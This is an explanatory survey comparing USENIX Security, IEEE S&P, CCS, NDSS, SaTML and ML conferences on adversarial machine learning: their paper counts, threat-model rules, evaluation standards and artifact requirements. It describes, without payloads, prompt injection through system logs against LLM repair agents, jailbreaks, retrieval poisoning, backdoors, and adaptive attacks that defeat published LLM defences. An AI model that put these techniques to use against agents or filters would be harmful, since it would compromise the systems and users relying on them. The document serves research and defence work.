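# USENIX Security compared with IEEE Security and Privacy, CCS, NDSS, SaTML and the machine-learning conferences for adversarial machine learning

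## The conferences and how much adversarial machine learning each publishes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Because these systems learn their behaviour from data, an attacker can target the training data, the inputs or the model itself, as well as the ordinary software around them. Papers on the subject appear at both security and machine-learning conferences. The leading security conferences, which researchers call the top four, are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The leading machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, all large and general. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), a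 smaller conference that began in 2023, specialises in the overlap between the two fields.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds malicious data to the training set to corrupt what the model learns. A backdoor is a hidden flaw, often the result of poisoning, that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Privacy attacks recover information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record (membership inference). Model stealing means reconstructing a model's parameters or copying its behaviour without the owner's permission. In prompt injection, the attacker targets a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, by planting instructions in material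 that it reads while working for someone else.

Prompt injection can work without a chat window. In a paper that USENIX lists as accepted for 2026, Dario Pasquini and colleagues attacked LLM agents that monitor computer systems and repair faults. They sent requests that caused errors, which put text of their choosing into the records the agents read. The agents acted on a false explanation of the fault and compromised the system they were maintaining. Jailbreaking is a related attack in which the attacker is the user, who words a request to get past the model's safety training.

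### Why conferences matter so much

A computer science researcher's standing rests largely on conference papers, rather than on journal articles as in most sciences. The leading conferences review full papers, reject most of them and publish the rest in permanent proceedings. They decide within months, which suits a fast-moving field.

*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) draws on Doupé's service on about 60 programme committees, the groups that review submissions and decide which to accept. At a typical top security conference, reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and the chairs assign them. The committee rejects some papers after a first round of reviews. The rest go through a second round, a written reply from the authors and a committee discussion. Doupé and his colleagues also interviewed 21 committee members, 12 of them chairs. One chair declined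 to blame authors for gaming the system, because it involves so much chance and their jobs depend on getting papers in. Nineteen interviewees said they judge a paper by its novelty, and nine named correctness. Acceptance at one of these conferences is therefore a stronger sign that reviewers found a paper new and interesting than that they checked every result.

### Who runs the venues and whom they serve

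USENIX, a membership association for people who work on advanced computing systems, runs USENIX Security for researchers, practitioners, system administrators and system programmers, and puts the full proceedings online for free. IEEE Security and Privacy, which many regulars call "Oakland", is older. IEEE has held it since 1980, also for researchers and practitioners, and its 47th meeting took place in San Francisco in May 2026. A technical community within the IEEE Computer Society sponsors it in cooperation with the International Association for Cryptologic Research, according to SoS-VO's *47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) runs CCS through its special interest group on security. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, hosts NDSS, which met in San Diego in February 2026.

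USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS cover the whole of computer security. A paper on poisoned training data competes for space with papers on processor flaws, cryptography, phishing and mobile networks, and its reviewers may come from any of those areas. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each run by its own non-profit organisation, cover every branch of machine learning and accept thousands of papers a year. Their papers on attacks appear alongside work on training methods, theory and applications.

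SaTML's founders wanted to bring together security and machine-learning researchers, who had been studying the same failures at separate conferences with different reviewers and habits of argument. The new conference gave them one committee and one programme. Nicolas Papernot, who co-created SaTML, also co-chaired its first two editions. The conference accepts research papers, systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers and position papers. SoK papers organise and re-examine existing work and need not contain a new attack or defence, while position papers argue for where the field should go. SaTML also runs competitions in which teams try to solve attack or defence tasks set by the organisers.

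Like SaTML, the top four security conferences publish systematization papers. At USENIX Security 2025, five papers in the machine-learning sessions were labeled SoK (systematization of knowledge). Three of the five were about reconstructing training data, which suggests that results on that topic are scattered enough to need organizing.

### Submissions and acceptances

USENIX Security 2025 received 2,385 submissions. Its chairs rejected 350 of them (14.7%) for breaking the submission rules, 245 in the first of the year's two cycles and 105 in the second. Doupé puts the acceptance rate at 17%. dblp, an open bibliography of computer science, lists 438 papers in *34th USENIX Security Symposium 2025* (2025), which is 18% of the submissions. Revised papers from an earlier round probably explain the difference between the two rates. The 438 papers are about 22% of the 2,035 submissions left after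 the chairs' rejections.

The chairs reported that six people each co-authored 20 or more submissions, including one on 36 and another on 39, and questioned how much such authors could have contributed to each paper. For 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* limited each author to seven papers per cycle and ended major revisions. Both changes affect the totals, so a rise or fall from 2025 to 2026 would not by itself show a change in interest.

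NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026, 113 from its summer cycle and 152 from its autumn cycle, and gave 194 of them a slot in the programme. For IEEE Security and Privacy, an unofficial tally by the GitHub user zhangzhangup, *Computer Security Conference Acceptance Rate*, lists 44 acceptances from 334 submissions in 2014 (13.2%) and 258 from 1,449 in 2024 (17.8%). If those numbers are right, submissions grew a little more than fourfold in ten years and acceptances nearly sixfold, so the conference became less selective.

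These figures come from different years and from sources of different quality. They cannot be used to rank the venues by size or selectivity without confirmed totals for USENIX Security 2026, IEEE Security and Privacy 2026, CCS 2026, SaTML 2026, NeurIPS and ICML. Even confirmed totals for NeurIPS and ICML would cover all of machine learning, so they would be little help in measuring work on attacks.

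### The share of machine-learning security

One way to estimate the share is to divide the number of papers in sessions whose titles mention machine learning, AI or language models by the total number of papers in the programme. This method relies on the organisers' grouping and requires no judgement about individual papers.

| Venue and programme | Papers covered | Papers in machine-learning sessions | Share |
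|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2025, complete | 438 | 100, in 11 sessions | 23% |
| NDSS 2026, first 42 sessions only | 163 | 19, in 5 sessions | 12%, partial |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | no count | no count | unknown |
| CCS 2025 | no count | no count | unknown |

The 12% in the NDSS row covers only 163 of the 265 accepted papers, so it is not an estimate for the whole conference. It comes from the contents pages of the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026), up to the session before "AI & Web Security", which mixes attacks on models with ordinary web security. IEEE's advance programme for its 2026 symposium does not give the titles of the technical sessions. It lists a keynote by Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, who works on mathematical guarantees that a model will withstand altered inputs, but a share cannot be calculated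 from one lecture. For CCS 2025, dblp lists a session called "Machine Learning and Security #1", which implies a series but does not provide a percentage either.

The rule leaves relevant papers out of even the complete count for USENIX Security. *BarraCUDA*, on how graphics processors in small devices leak the weights of neural networks, is about model stealing, but the organisers put it under hardware security. A study of whether phishing detectors that compare the look of web pages can withstand evasion went under web and mobile security. This is partly because USENIX tells authors to file an attack on a machine-learning system for detecting phishing websites under web security, although such an attack is also adversarial machine learning.

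NDSS spread its adversarial machine learning papers more widely across sessions. Internet Society contents pages list a prompt-injection attack on LLM agents under web and content security, a jailbreak method under malware and reverse engineering, a backdoor attack on neural networks under privacy and measurement, and, in a network-security session, an attack that hides malicious traffic from machine-learning detectors. Judging by titles, at least ten of the 163 papers outside the AI sessions are about attacking or defending a model. Adding ten would raise the partial figure from 12% to 18%, so much of the apparent gap between NDSS and USENIX Security comes from how the organisers grouped their papers.

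The rule also includes papers that are not about adversarial machine learning. One of the 100 at USENIX Security surveys software that extracts attackers' techniques from written threat reports, and others concern computation on encrypted data, which protects privacy but involves no attack on a model's behaviour. Two of the 19 at NDSS apply models to other security problems, one using LLMs to simulate dishonest employees and the other using deep learning to detect attacks on websites.

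Papers that use AI as a tool distort looser counts, such as a search for words in titles, far more. At USENIX Security 2025, twelve papers outside the eleven sessions have "LLM" or "large language model" in their titles. In nine of them, researchers used LLMs to find and patch software flaws, generate test inputs, read privacy policies, guess passwords and eavesdrop on headphones. The 2026 edition has many more papers that use AI as a tool, including *XGuardian*, which catches cheats in shooting games from the way players aim. Counting all of these as adversarial machine learning would instead measure how widely security researchers now use AI, which is probably growing faster than adversarial machine learning research.

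### What the programmes show about subject matter

At USENIX Security 2025, 45 of the 100 papers in the machine-learning sessions were about language models. They were spread across five sessions, including one on jailbreaking and prompt theft. The other 55 covered older topics, with sessions on images, robustness, backdoors and poisoning, and federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In another session, six of the nine papers were about speech or audio. Three of the language-model papers presented attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can change the answer or block it.

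USENIX opened its 2026 machine-learning sessions with eight papers, all on poisoning or backdoors. One of them, by Tong Liu and colleagues, applies software security to model files and involves no poisoned training data. They studied pickle, a file format that many developers use to save and share models and that can carry hostile code. They found 22 ways in which common machine-learning software loads pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them.

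At NDSS 2026, two of the three papers in one AI session showed how to recover a neural network's design from the hardware it ran on, one from inside a protected region of an Intel processor and the other from a graphics chip's electromagnetic emissions. Three of the four papers in another session concerned watermarks, which are hidden marks that let an owner trace generated text or a copied dataset. Prompt injection appears in the titles of three of the 163 papers, compared with one of the 438 at USENIX Security 2025. The difference may be due more to timing than to either committee's preferences, since NDSS met six months later and work on LLM agents was growing quickly in between.

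## What each venue accepts and the threat model it demands

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. Machine-learning papers often reduce it to one line of mathematics, while several security conferences now ask for a plausible attacker and a description of the system around the model. An attack that suits one kind of conference can therefore be out of scope at another.

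### The formula in machine-learning papers

Most research on evasion starts from an optimisation problem:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The model f turns an input into a prediction, and the loss L measures how wrong that prediction is. Training reduces the loss, while the attacker tries to increase it by adding a change δ (delta) to the input. The size of that change is ‖δ‖, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed.

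Researchers measure the size of a perturbation δ in several ways. Often ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel value, and a common limit for colour images is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. The picture usually looks the same to a person.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε, and repeats.

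The result estimates worst-case accuracy, which gives a model credit for an image only if it is right under every allowed change. PGD cannot try every change, so a weak search makes a model look safer than it is. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) also objects that a defence that removes most but not all of the harmful changes around every image scores 0%, the same as no defence.

### What security researchers add

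The formula fixes most of the threat model in advance. The attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the parameters and can feed altered pixels straight into the model. The formula omits money, time, the risk of getting caught and everything outside f.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They ask authors to specify the attacker's view of every component of the system, and to estimate what an attack costs the attacker and what a defence costs the defender.

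One example is Facebook's defence against spam, which first checks whether a post comes from an automated script, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether its activity looks abnormal. A classifier examines the content only after these checks. A spammer who fails usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the first layer blocks the rapid repeated queries that many published attacks need.

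*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) goes further and argues that if an outsider has direct, unrestricted access to a company's model, something else has probably gone wrong already, such as a weak password or a data leak. The altered image may then matter less than the company's other problems.

### The written rules

USENIX describes USENIX Security 2027 as a systems security venue, and its chairs will desk-reject machine-learning papers that they consider out of scope, which means rejecting them without full review. Papers on the security or privacy of machine learning should include a threat model with four elements:

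- the attackers the authors have in mind
- the threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system open to attack
- the generality of the attack
- its practicality

A robustness paper also needs an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance, so work on coping with random noise in data does not qualify. Adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, are on USENIX's list of suitable attacks, so the formula is not off-topic in itself. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists the security and the privacy of machine learning as separate topics, and under both it tells authors to read these rules to avoid desk rejection.

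ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has the same four elements in the same order. Both texts explain threat surfaces with the same phrase, "including but not limited to the underlying machine learning algorithm". One set of organisers probably adapted the other's wording, or both used an earlier text.

CCS is stricter than USENIX in several ways. It requires threat models that are plausible in practice and experiments that match them. Its example of generality is an attack that works across model architectures or families. It excludes collections of examples and trial-and-error probes, so a list of prompts that happened to jailbreak a chatbot would not qualify. Purely theoretical work must offer a security insight that someone could act on.

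CCS lets authors use the short statement explaining their choice of track to argue that their paper needs no threat model. USENIX mentions no such exemption. CCS is the only one of the top four whose current rules exclude systematization papers.

NDSS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 does not list the elements of a threat model, but a sub-committee screens papers whose topic looks doubtful and may reject them without review. Examples include papers whose contribution is primarily in AI or machine learning and papers built around a mathematical proof with no implementation or evaluation. NDSS still welcomes work on the security of systems based on machine learning and LLMs. The new idea should therefore be in security, such as a way past a working spam filter, rather than in machine learning, such as a faster way to compute δ.

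IEEE S&P's *Call for Papers* for 2026 includes four topics on machine learning: new attacks on machine-learning systems, the confidentiality and privacy of data in those systems, the systems' integrity and availability, and the verification of security and privacy properties. The rules on scope and submission contain no special threat-model requirement for these topics, so reviewers decide whether an attacker is realistic enough. Under the general rules, theoretical papers must make a convincing case that they matter in practice, and the conference may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy. IEEE S&P kept both rules for 2027.

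IEEE SaTML's 2025 call for papers does not require a threat model. It covers attacks, defences and verification, along with fairness and interpretability. SaTML asks reviewers to judge relevance, novelty, execution and presentation. The topics announced for 2026 are almost identical.

The machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS do not ask for a threat model in their 2026 calls for papers. ICML's *Call For Papers* places robustness, privacy and safety under "trustworthy machine learning". ICML wants clear claims, backed by reproducible experiments or sound theory, that will interest machine-learning researchers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* includes neither security nor robustness in its long list of topics, but the list is open-ended, and NeurIPS encourages analysis of the limitations of existing methods, which many attack papers provide.

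### One attack under every rule

Suppose a research team invents a better way to choose the step size in PGD. In the laboratory version of their paper, they download an image classifier with all its parameters and limit each pixel change to 8 out of 255. Their method cuts the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 2%, compared with 5% for the best earlier method. The paper defines its attacker only by a mathematical formula.

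The team then redesigns the idea to attack the filter that an online marketplace uses to block adverts for counterfeit medicine. The attacker is now a seller who wants an advert to stay up for a day. The seller sees only whether the advert appears, and may lose an account with each failed upload. So the team trains a substitute model, runs PGD on that, and uploads pictures only to check which altered ones also fool the real filter. The changes have to survive the site's resizing and compression. The team replaces the limit ε with a practical requirement that buyers can still read the advert. The team tests filters from three companies and reports the accounts lost and hours worked for each successful advert.

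The table applies the written rules to both versions. Reviewers could still decide otherwise.

| Venue | Laboratory version | Filter version |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Poor fit: no realistic attacker, no threat surface beyond the model | Good fit, perhaps under web security |
| CCS 2026 | Poor fit: no plausible scenario or usable security insight | Good fit if it works on several kinds of model |
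| NDSS 2027 | Poor fit: the contribution is mainly in machine learning | Good fit: it concerns a working system |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | Possible: new attacks are a listed topic, and reviewers judge relevance | Good fit |
| SaTML, 2025 rules | Good fit | Good fit |
| ICML 2026 | Good fit, as robustness research | Possible, if the method is useful beyond this filter |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Good fit, as analysis of existing models | Possible, as interdisciplinary work |

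The team could make the laboratory version a better fit for CCS by studying a product built on a model whose parameters anyone can download. Full access to the model would then be a realistic assumption, and the team could show what happens to the product when the model fails. Adding a criminal to the introduction would not be enough, because the experiments would still have no connection to that criminal.

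CCS could also dismiss the filter version as trial and error if the team reported only forty adverts that got through, with no method behind them. USENIX would probably file the paper under web security, as it does attacks on phishing detectors. If the team chose the machine-learning track at CCS, they would be expected to explain why they had not chosen a track such as web security.

### How published papers compare with real attacks

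Conferences can publish unrealistic threat models whatever their rules, so studies of the published papers are a useful check. The best known, by Apruzzese and colleagues, appeared at SaTML in 2023. Four of its six authors worked in industry. The six analysed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS from 2019 to 2021.

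| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focus on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Consider evasion | 52% |
| Consider only deep learning | 89% |
| Run their evaluation on images | 63% |
| Consider malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experiment on real machine-learning systems | 20% |
| Never mention economics | 27% |

Security conferences were thus publishing much work close to the laboratory version. The study also found that papers used the same terms for different attackers. Some called an attacker "white-box", meaning fully informed, only if the attacker had the training data. Others used the term for an attacker without the data, and another called almost the same attacker "gray-box". Readers who compared results by label alone could be comparing different problems. The study recommends describing an attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero, and specifying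 which component it refers to.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" examines phishing pages that a security company's image-based detector marked as uncertain in July 2022. There were 9,174 such pages, and the researchers looked through about 4,600 to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the tricks were simple, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping (20). None of these requires computing gradients, although the researchers could not rule out that attackers had done so. The sample may also omit the most successful attacks, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

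The study also shows that the effort behind an attack is hard to measure, because query counts and human time can rank attacks differently. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners used 320 queries, but the work took two people 42 days. The third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

These 88 papers predate ChatGPT and the current rules, so the percentages describe past practice. There is no later comparable count for the same four conferences, but newer studies cover parts of the question.

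*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, which an evasion attack with full knowledge requires. The figure rose to 34.6% without the requirement for model access. Query limits also differed from those in research. Of 11 query-based evasion attacks with a finite query count, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents allowed. More common answers were no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 and no limit (about 16% each).

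Poisoning research had a similar mismatch. Of 16 papers the team compared with the survey, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, while most companies drew either very little or a large part of their data from public sources. Still, each of the six attacks studied was possible at some companies. The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional groups. They excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their figures are weak evidence about companies that build on someone else's language model.

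*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews studies of LLM agents that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. It reports that 55.9% of the studies used simulated or offline material and 32.4% used the real web. None tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial deep research product. The studies come from many venues, so the figures cannot show whether the top four have improved, but the gap between laboratory and deployment found in work on image classifiers clearly persists in work on agents.

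The balance between attack and defence papers is harder to update. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in systematization papers, and the balance depends heavily on the subject. A USENIX Security 2025 paper on reconstructing training data in federated learning cites 50 attacks and 28 defences. An IEEE Security and Privacy 2023 paper on mathematical guarantees of robustness cites 19 attacks and 162 defences.

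### The case for the worst case

Defenders of the formula reply that it measures a property of the model, regardless of who is attacking it today. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates the reasons for studying adversarial robustness. A team protecting a spam filter from real spammers needs a different kind of evaluation from a team measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. Criminals may have little to gain from confusing the car, but its makers still want to know how badly its vision can fail. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise treats the adversary as a tool for studying worst-case behaviour in high-stakes uses.

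Assuming a knowledgeable attacker also makes sense for security, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on them then fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends granting the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may reasonably assume perfect knowledge. They add that companies can reasonably deal with more common threats first, because security evaluations are costly.

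The worst-case argument is strongest when someone claims a defence works. If no change within ε can fool a model, no attacker limited to such changes can fool it, whatever their knowledge or resources. A successful attack in the laboratory proves less, because it shows that a harmful change exists, but finding that change may take access that no outsider has. Even a perfect defence covers only changes within ε. Phishers who blur or crop a logo change many pixels by far more than 8 out of 255, so a model with perfect worst-case accuracy could still miss their pages.

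Cost is the better guide for a company choosing which defences to pay for, or for anyone judging the risk to a product already in use. Cost estimates can go out of date quickly, though. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious trace, not computing an adversarial example. Once someone shares such a tool, an attack that most criminals couldn't afford may become cheap.

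The formula is hard to apply to language models. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against LLMs, argues that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones. A jailbreak has no single correct answer to serve as y, and ε has no obvious equivalent because there is no agreed way to measure how far a reworded request is from the original. The four elements that USENIX and CCS ask for are easier to apply. For a prompt injection, authors can state who plants the text, which documents the agent reads, how many models the attack works on and what the attacker gains.

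## How evidence is checked

Authors who propose a defence have to show that the attacker in their threat model cannot get past it. Reviewers judge the tests from the written paper. At some conferences a separate committee also runs the code, and it can confirm that the published numbers are real, but not whether the authors tried hard enough to break their own defence.

### What makes a test of a defence convincing

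Suppose a company puts a filter in front of an LLM agent that reads documents. Researchers try 200 prompt injections from earlier papers. The agent obeys 120 (60%) without the filter and 4 (2%) with it. The filter looks strong, but the people who wrote the injections had never seen it.

A real attacker can notice a failure and try again. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

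1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Repetition alone therefore raises the attack success rate from 2% to 64%. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, also learns from each failure and might succeed in, say, 85 tasks out of 100. The filter is the same in both tests, but the 2% measured how well it recognises old attacks.

It also matters how often the filter disrupts ordinary users by blocking harmless documents. Suppose it blocks 1% of them (its false-positive rate), and the agent reads 10,000 documents a day, ten of them malicious. Even if the filter catches all ten, it also blocks about 100 harmless documents, so roughly ten alarms in eleven are false. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) call overlooking this effect the base rate fallacy. Reporting only the share of attacks caught is also misleading, because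 a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

A fair baseline shows whether a new method is worth its complexity. Arp and colleagues re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding flaws in source code, and found that a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. For the document filter, a fair comparison would include the best existing filter, tuned with equal care, and a simple method such as checking for a list of suspicious phrases.

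Unrealistic data can produce misleading results even when the code is correct. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. It detected 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in every eleven apps were harmless. In the first dataset, the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector was partly recognising which store an app came from.

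### Adaptive attacks at both kinds of conference

The practice of attacking other researchers' defences developed jointly at security and machine-learning conferences. At IEEE Security and Privacy in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested defensive distillation, a training method presented there a year earlier. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded every time.

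Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this approach in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", published at ICML in 2018. They examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient hard to compute or useless to the attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and reported at NeurIPS 2020 that they could get past all of them. The researchers who proposed these defences had generally tried adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence. Researchers have little incentive to attack their own defence strongly, so readers have to check what they tried, even if they call the attacks adaptive.

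In a 2024 SaTML competition, teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, and other teams then tried to extract it. The organisers reported that attackers got past every defence at least once.

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team considers the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences a decade ago, because many authors reuse a fixed list of old prompts.

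Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power, so they tested the worst case and did not measure how much computing an attack needs. They also kept each defence's original tests where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its authors have an interest in showing that existing ones are weak, but the larger re-evaluation also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

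Neither USENIX nor ACM CCS mentions adaptive attacks in its written rules for machine-learning papers. CCS comes closer, since it requires experiments that match the threat model. Reviewers therefore decide whether a defence paper has to include a serious adaptive attack.

### Two studies of published papers

In a USENIX Security 2022 paper, Arp and colleagues examined how often flawed experiments get through review. They checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the top four security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then resolved any disagreements with a third reviewer present.

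Every paper had at least three of the ten problems. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem in at least part of the study. In 73%, the researchers used information during training that they would not have in practice, such as details of the test data. Testing only in the laboratory, choosing unsuitable performance measures and failing to properly consider attacks on the learning system each affected more than half of the papers. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems found.

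The team also wrote to the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. On average, they agreed with 63% of the findings about their work, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one of the problems.

These 30 papers, all older than today's language models, use machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware or intrusions. Few of the findings are about attacks on the models themselves, but the findings show that committees at leading security conferences accepted weak machine-learning experiments.

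*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which NDSS accepted for 2026, updated the method. Fifteen researchers read all 72 papers they could find from 2023 and 2024 in which an LLM was essential to security research. The papers came from the same four security conferences and four software-engineering conferences. Thirty-eight were about the security or safety of LLMs themselves, and the others used LLMs for jobs such as finding software flaws. Two people checked each paper for nine problems.

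| Problem | Papers affected, at least in part |
|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 of 72 |
| Test data that the model had seen, or probably had | 47 of 72 |
| Conclusions stretched to models the authors had not tested | 34 of 72 |
| Inputs too long for the model, so that part was cut off | 24 of 72 |
| One fixed or unsuitable prompt for every experiment | 23 of 72 |

Every paper had at least one problem, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems. None of them discussed missing model details, which counted as a problem even if a paper left out only the exact version or how far the model had been compressed.

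The exact version of a model can change a result a great deal. Evertz and colleagues ran the same set of attacks, 1,000 attempts in all, on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a later team that gets a different number cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or came from a different version.

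The count of 47 papers for test data is less certain and could be too high. In 27 of them, the reviewers marked the problem as likely, usually because the data had been online before the model's training ended. The team then tested seven models on one widely used collection of software flaws, giving them the first half of each of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 pieces of code. None of the models could complete any of them, so data that was available online may not have been in the training set.

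Neither study can be used to compare venues. Arp and colleagues picked 30 papers to cover many topics, so their sample is not random and includes too few papers from each conference. Evertz and colleagues included every paper that met their criteria but published only combined results, to avoid embarrassing individual authors. Neither sample contains a paper from SaTML, NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The two teams also used different lists of problems, so the fall in the minimum number of problems per paper from three to one does not show that standards rose.

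### What authors have to hand over

Artifacts, meaning the code, data, models and scripts behind a paper, let other people look for such problems. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers published at the top four security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no code for 60% of the papers. Of the artifacts they found, 56% would not run, even after up to an hour of setup and debugging.

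In 2020, USENIX Security set up a committee to evaluate artifacts, but taking part was voluntary. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change afterwards in how often authors at the four conferences shared code. Artifacts that a committee had evaluated worked more often than others, perhaps partly because authors with tidy code were more willing to submit it.

USENIX Security and CCS now require authors to account for their artifacts before review. For USENIX Security 2027, every submission needs an "Open Science" appendix that describes the artifacts and links to them anonymously, or explains why they cannot be provided. Acceptable reasons include licences and the risk of harm. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload the files and may not change them later. USENIX accepts papers on the condition that authors release everything that can be public.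 Tests of whether the artifacts work and reproduce the results remain optional.

Under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* for 2026, a paper loses its acceptance if its artifacts fail the availability check. The artifacts must be in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, because a GitHub page can change or disappear.

The CCS 2026 rules are similar, but some penalties are harsher. The chairs desk-reject papers that link to empty or dubious artifacts, and reject papers if the authors change the files after the deadline. Authors who discover that the files contradict the paper must withdraw it. For data too large to host anonymously, CCS accepts a smaller sample if it is enough to check the method and main claims.

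For 2027, USENIX Security has also stopped taking replication submissions, a category for papers that repeat someone else's study. Researchers who break a published defence with a new attack can still submit the attack as original work.

IEEE S&P strongly encourages artifacts at submission for 2027 but does not require them. It also encourages authors to submit proofs for theoretical papers as artifacts. At the 2026 symposium, authors could request an evaluation after acceptance and choose which badges to seek. According to the symposium's *Artifact Evaluation Process*, a "reproduced" badge means the committee obtained results that support the main claims, within a reasonable tolerance. Experiments should take no more than a day, so authors prepare reduced versions of longer ones.

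After NDSS accepts a paper, its authors can choose to have their artifact evaluated. If it passes, NDSS prints badges on the paper's first page and adds a two-page appendix about the artifact.

NeurIPS relies more on a checklist that authors must complete than on inspection. The checklist appears with the paper and covers, among other things, whether the claims match the results, what the limitations are, how much computing the experiments needed and whether others can get the code. Authors may answer "no", and reviewers should not reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. The checklist has to suit all of machine learning and has no question about adaptive attacks. Readers can still learn from an honest "no" something that a security paper from before the open-science rules might have left out.

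### What readers can see of the reviews

IEEE Security and Privacy prints a meta-review, a review summary of up to 500 words, with every accepted paper. It lists the committee's reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns. Authors can add a reply with the same word limit, or fix a problem and have the concern removed. If reviewers accepted a defence but thought the adaptive attack used to test it was weak, a reader could find that concern in the paper. The calls for USENIX Security 2027 and CCS 2026 contain no such rule.

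ICLR and NeurIPS use OpenReview, a website that can show full reviews and the authors' replies. ICLR publishes them for both accepted and rejected papers, while NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors opt in. A reader can follow an argument about a defence from the first objection to the final decision. Full reviews take longer to read than a meta-review, and individual reviewers may be wrong, but they show disagreements that a short summary would play down.

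SaTML's reviewers can reject a badly tested defence under the execution criterion, but a reader cannot tell from an acceptance alone how much weight they gave that criterion.

### Counting reproduced results

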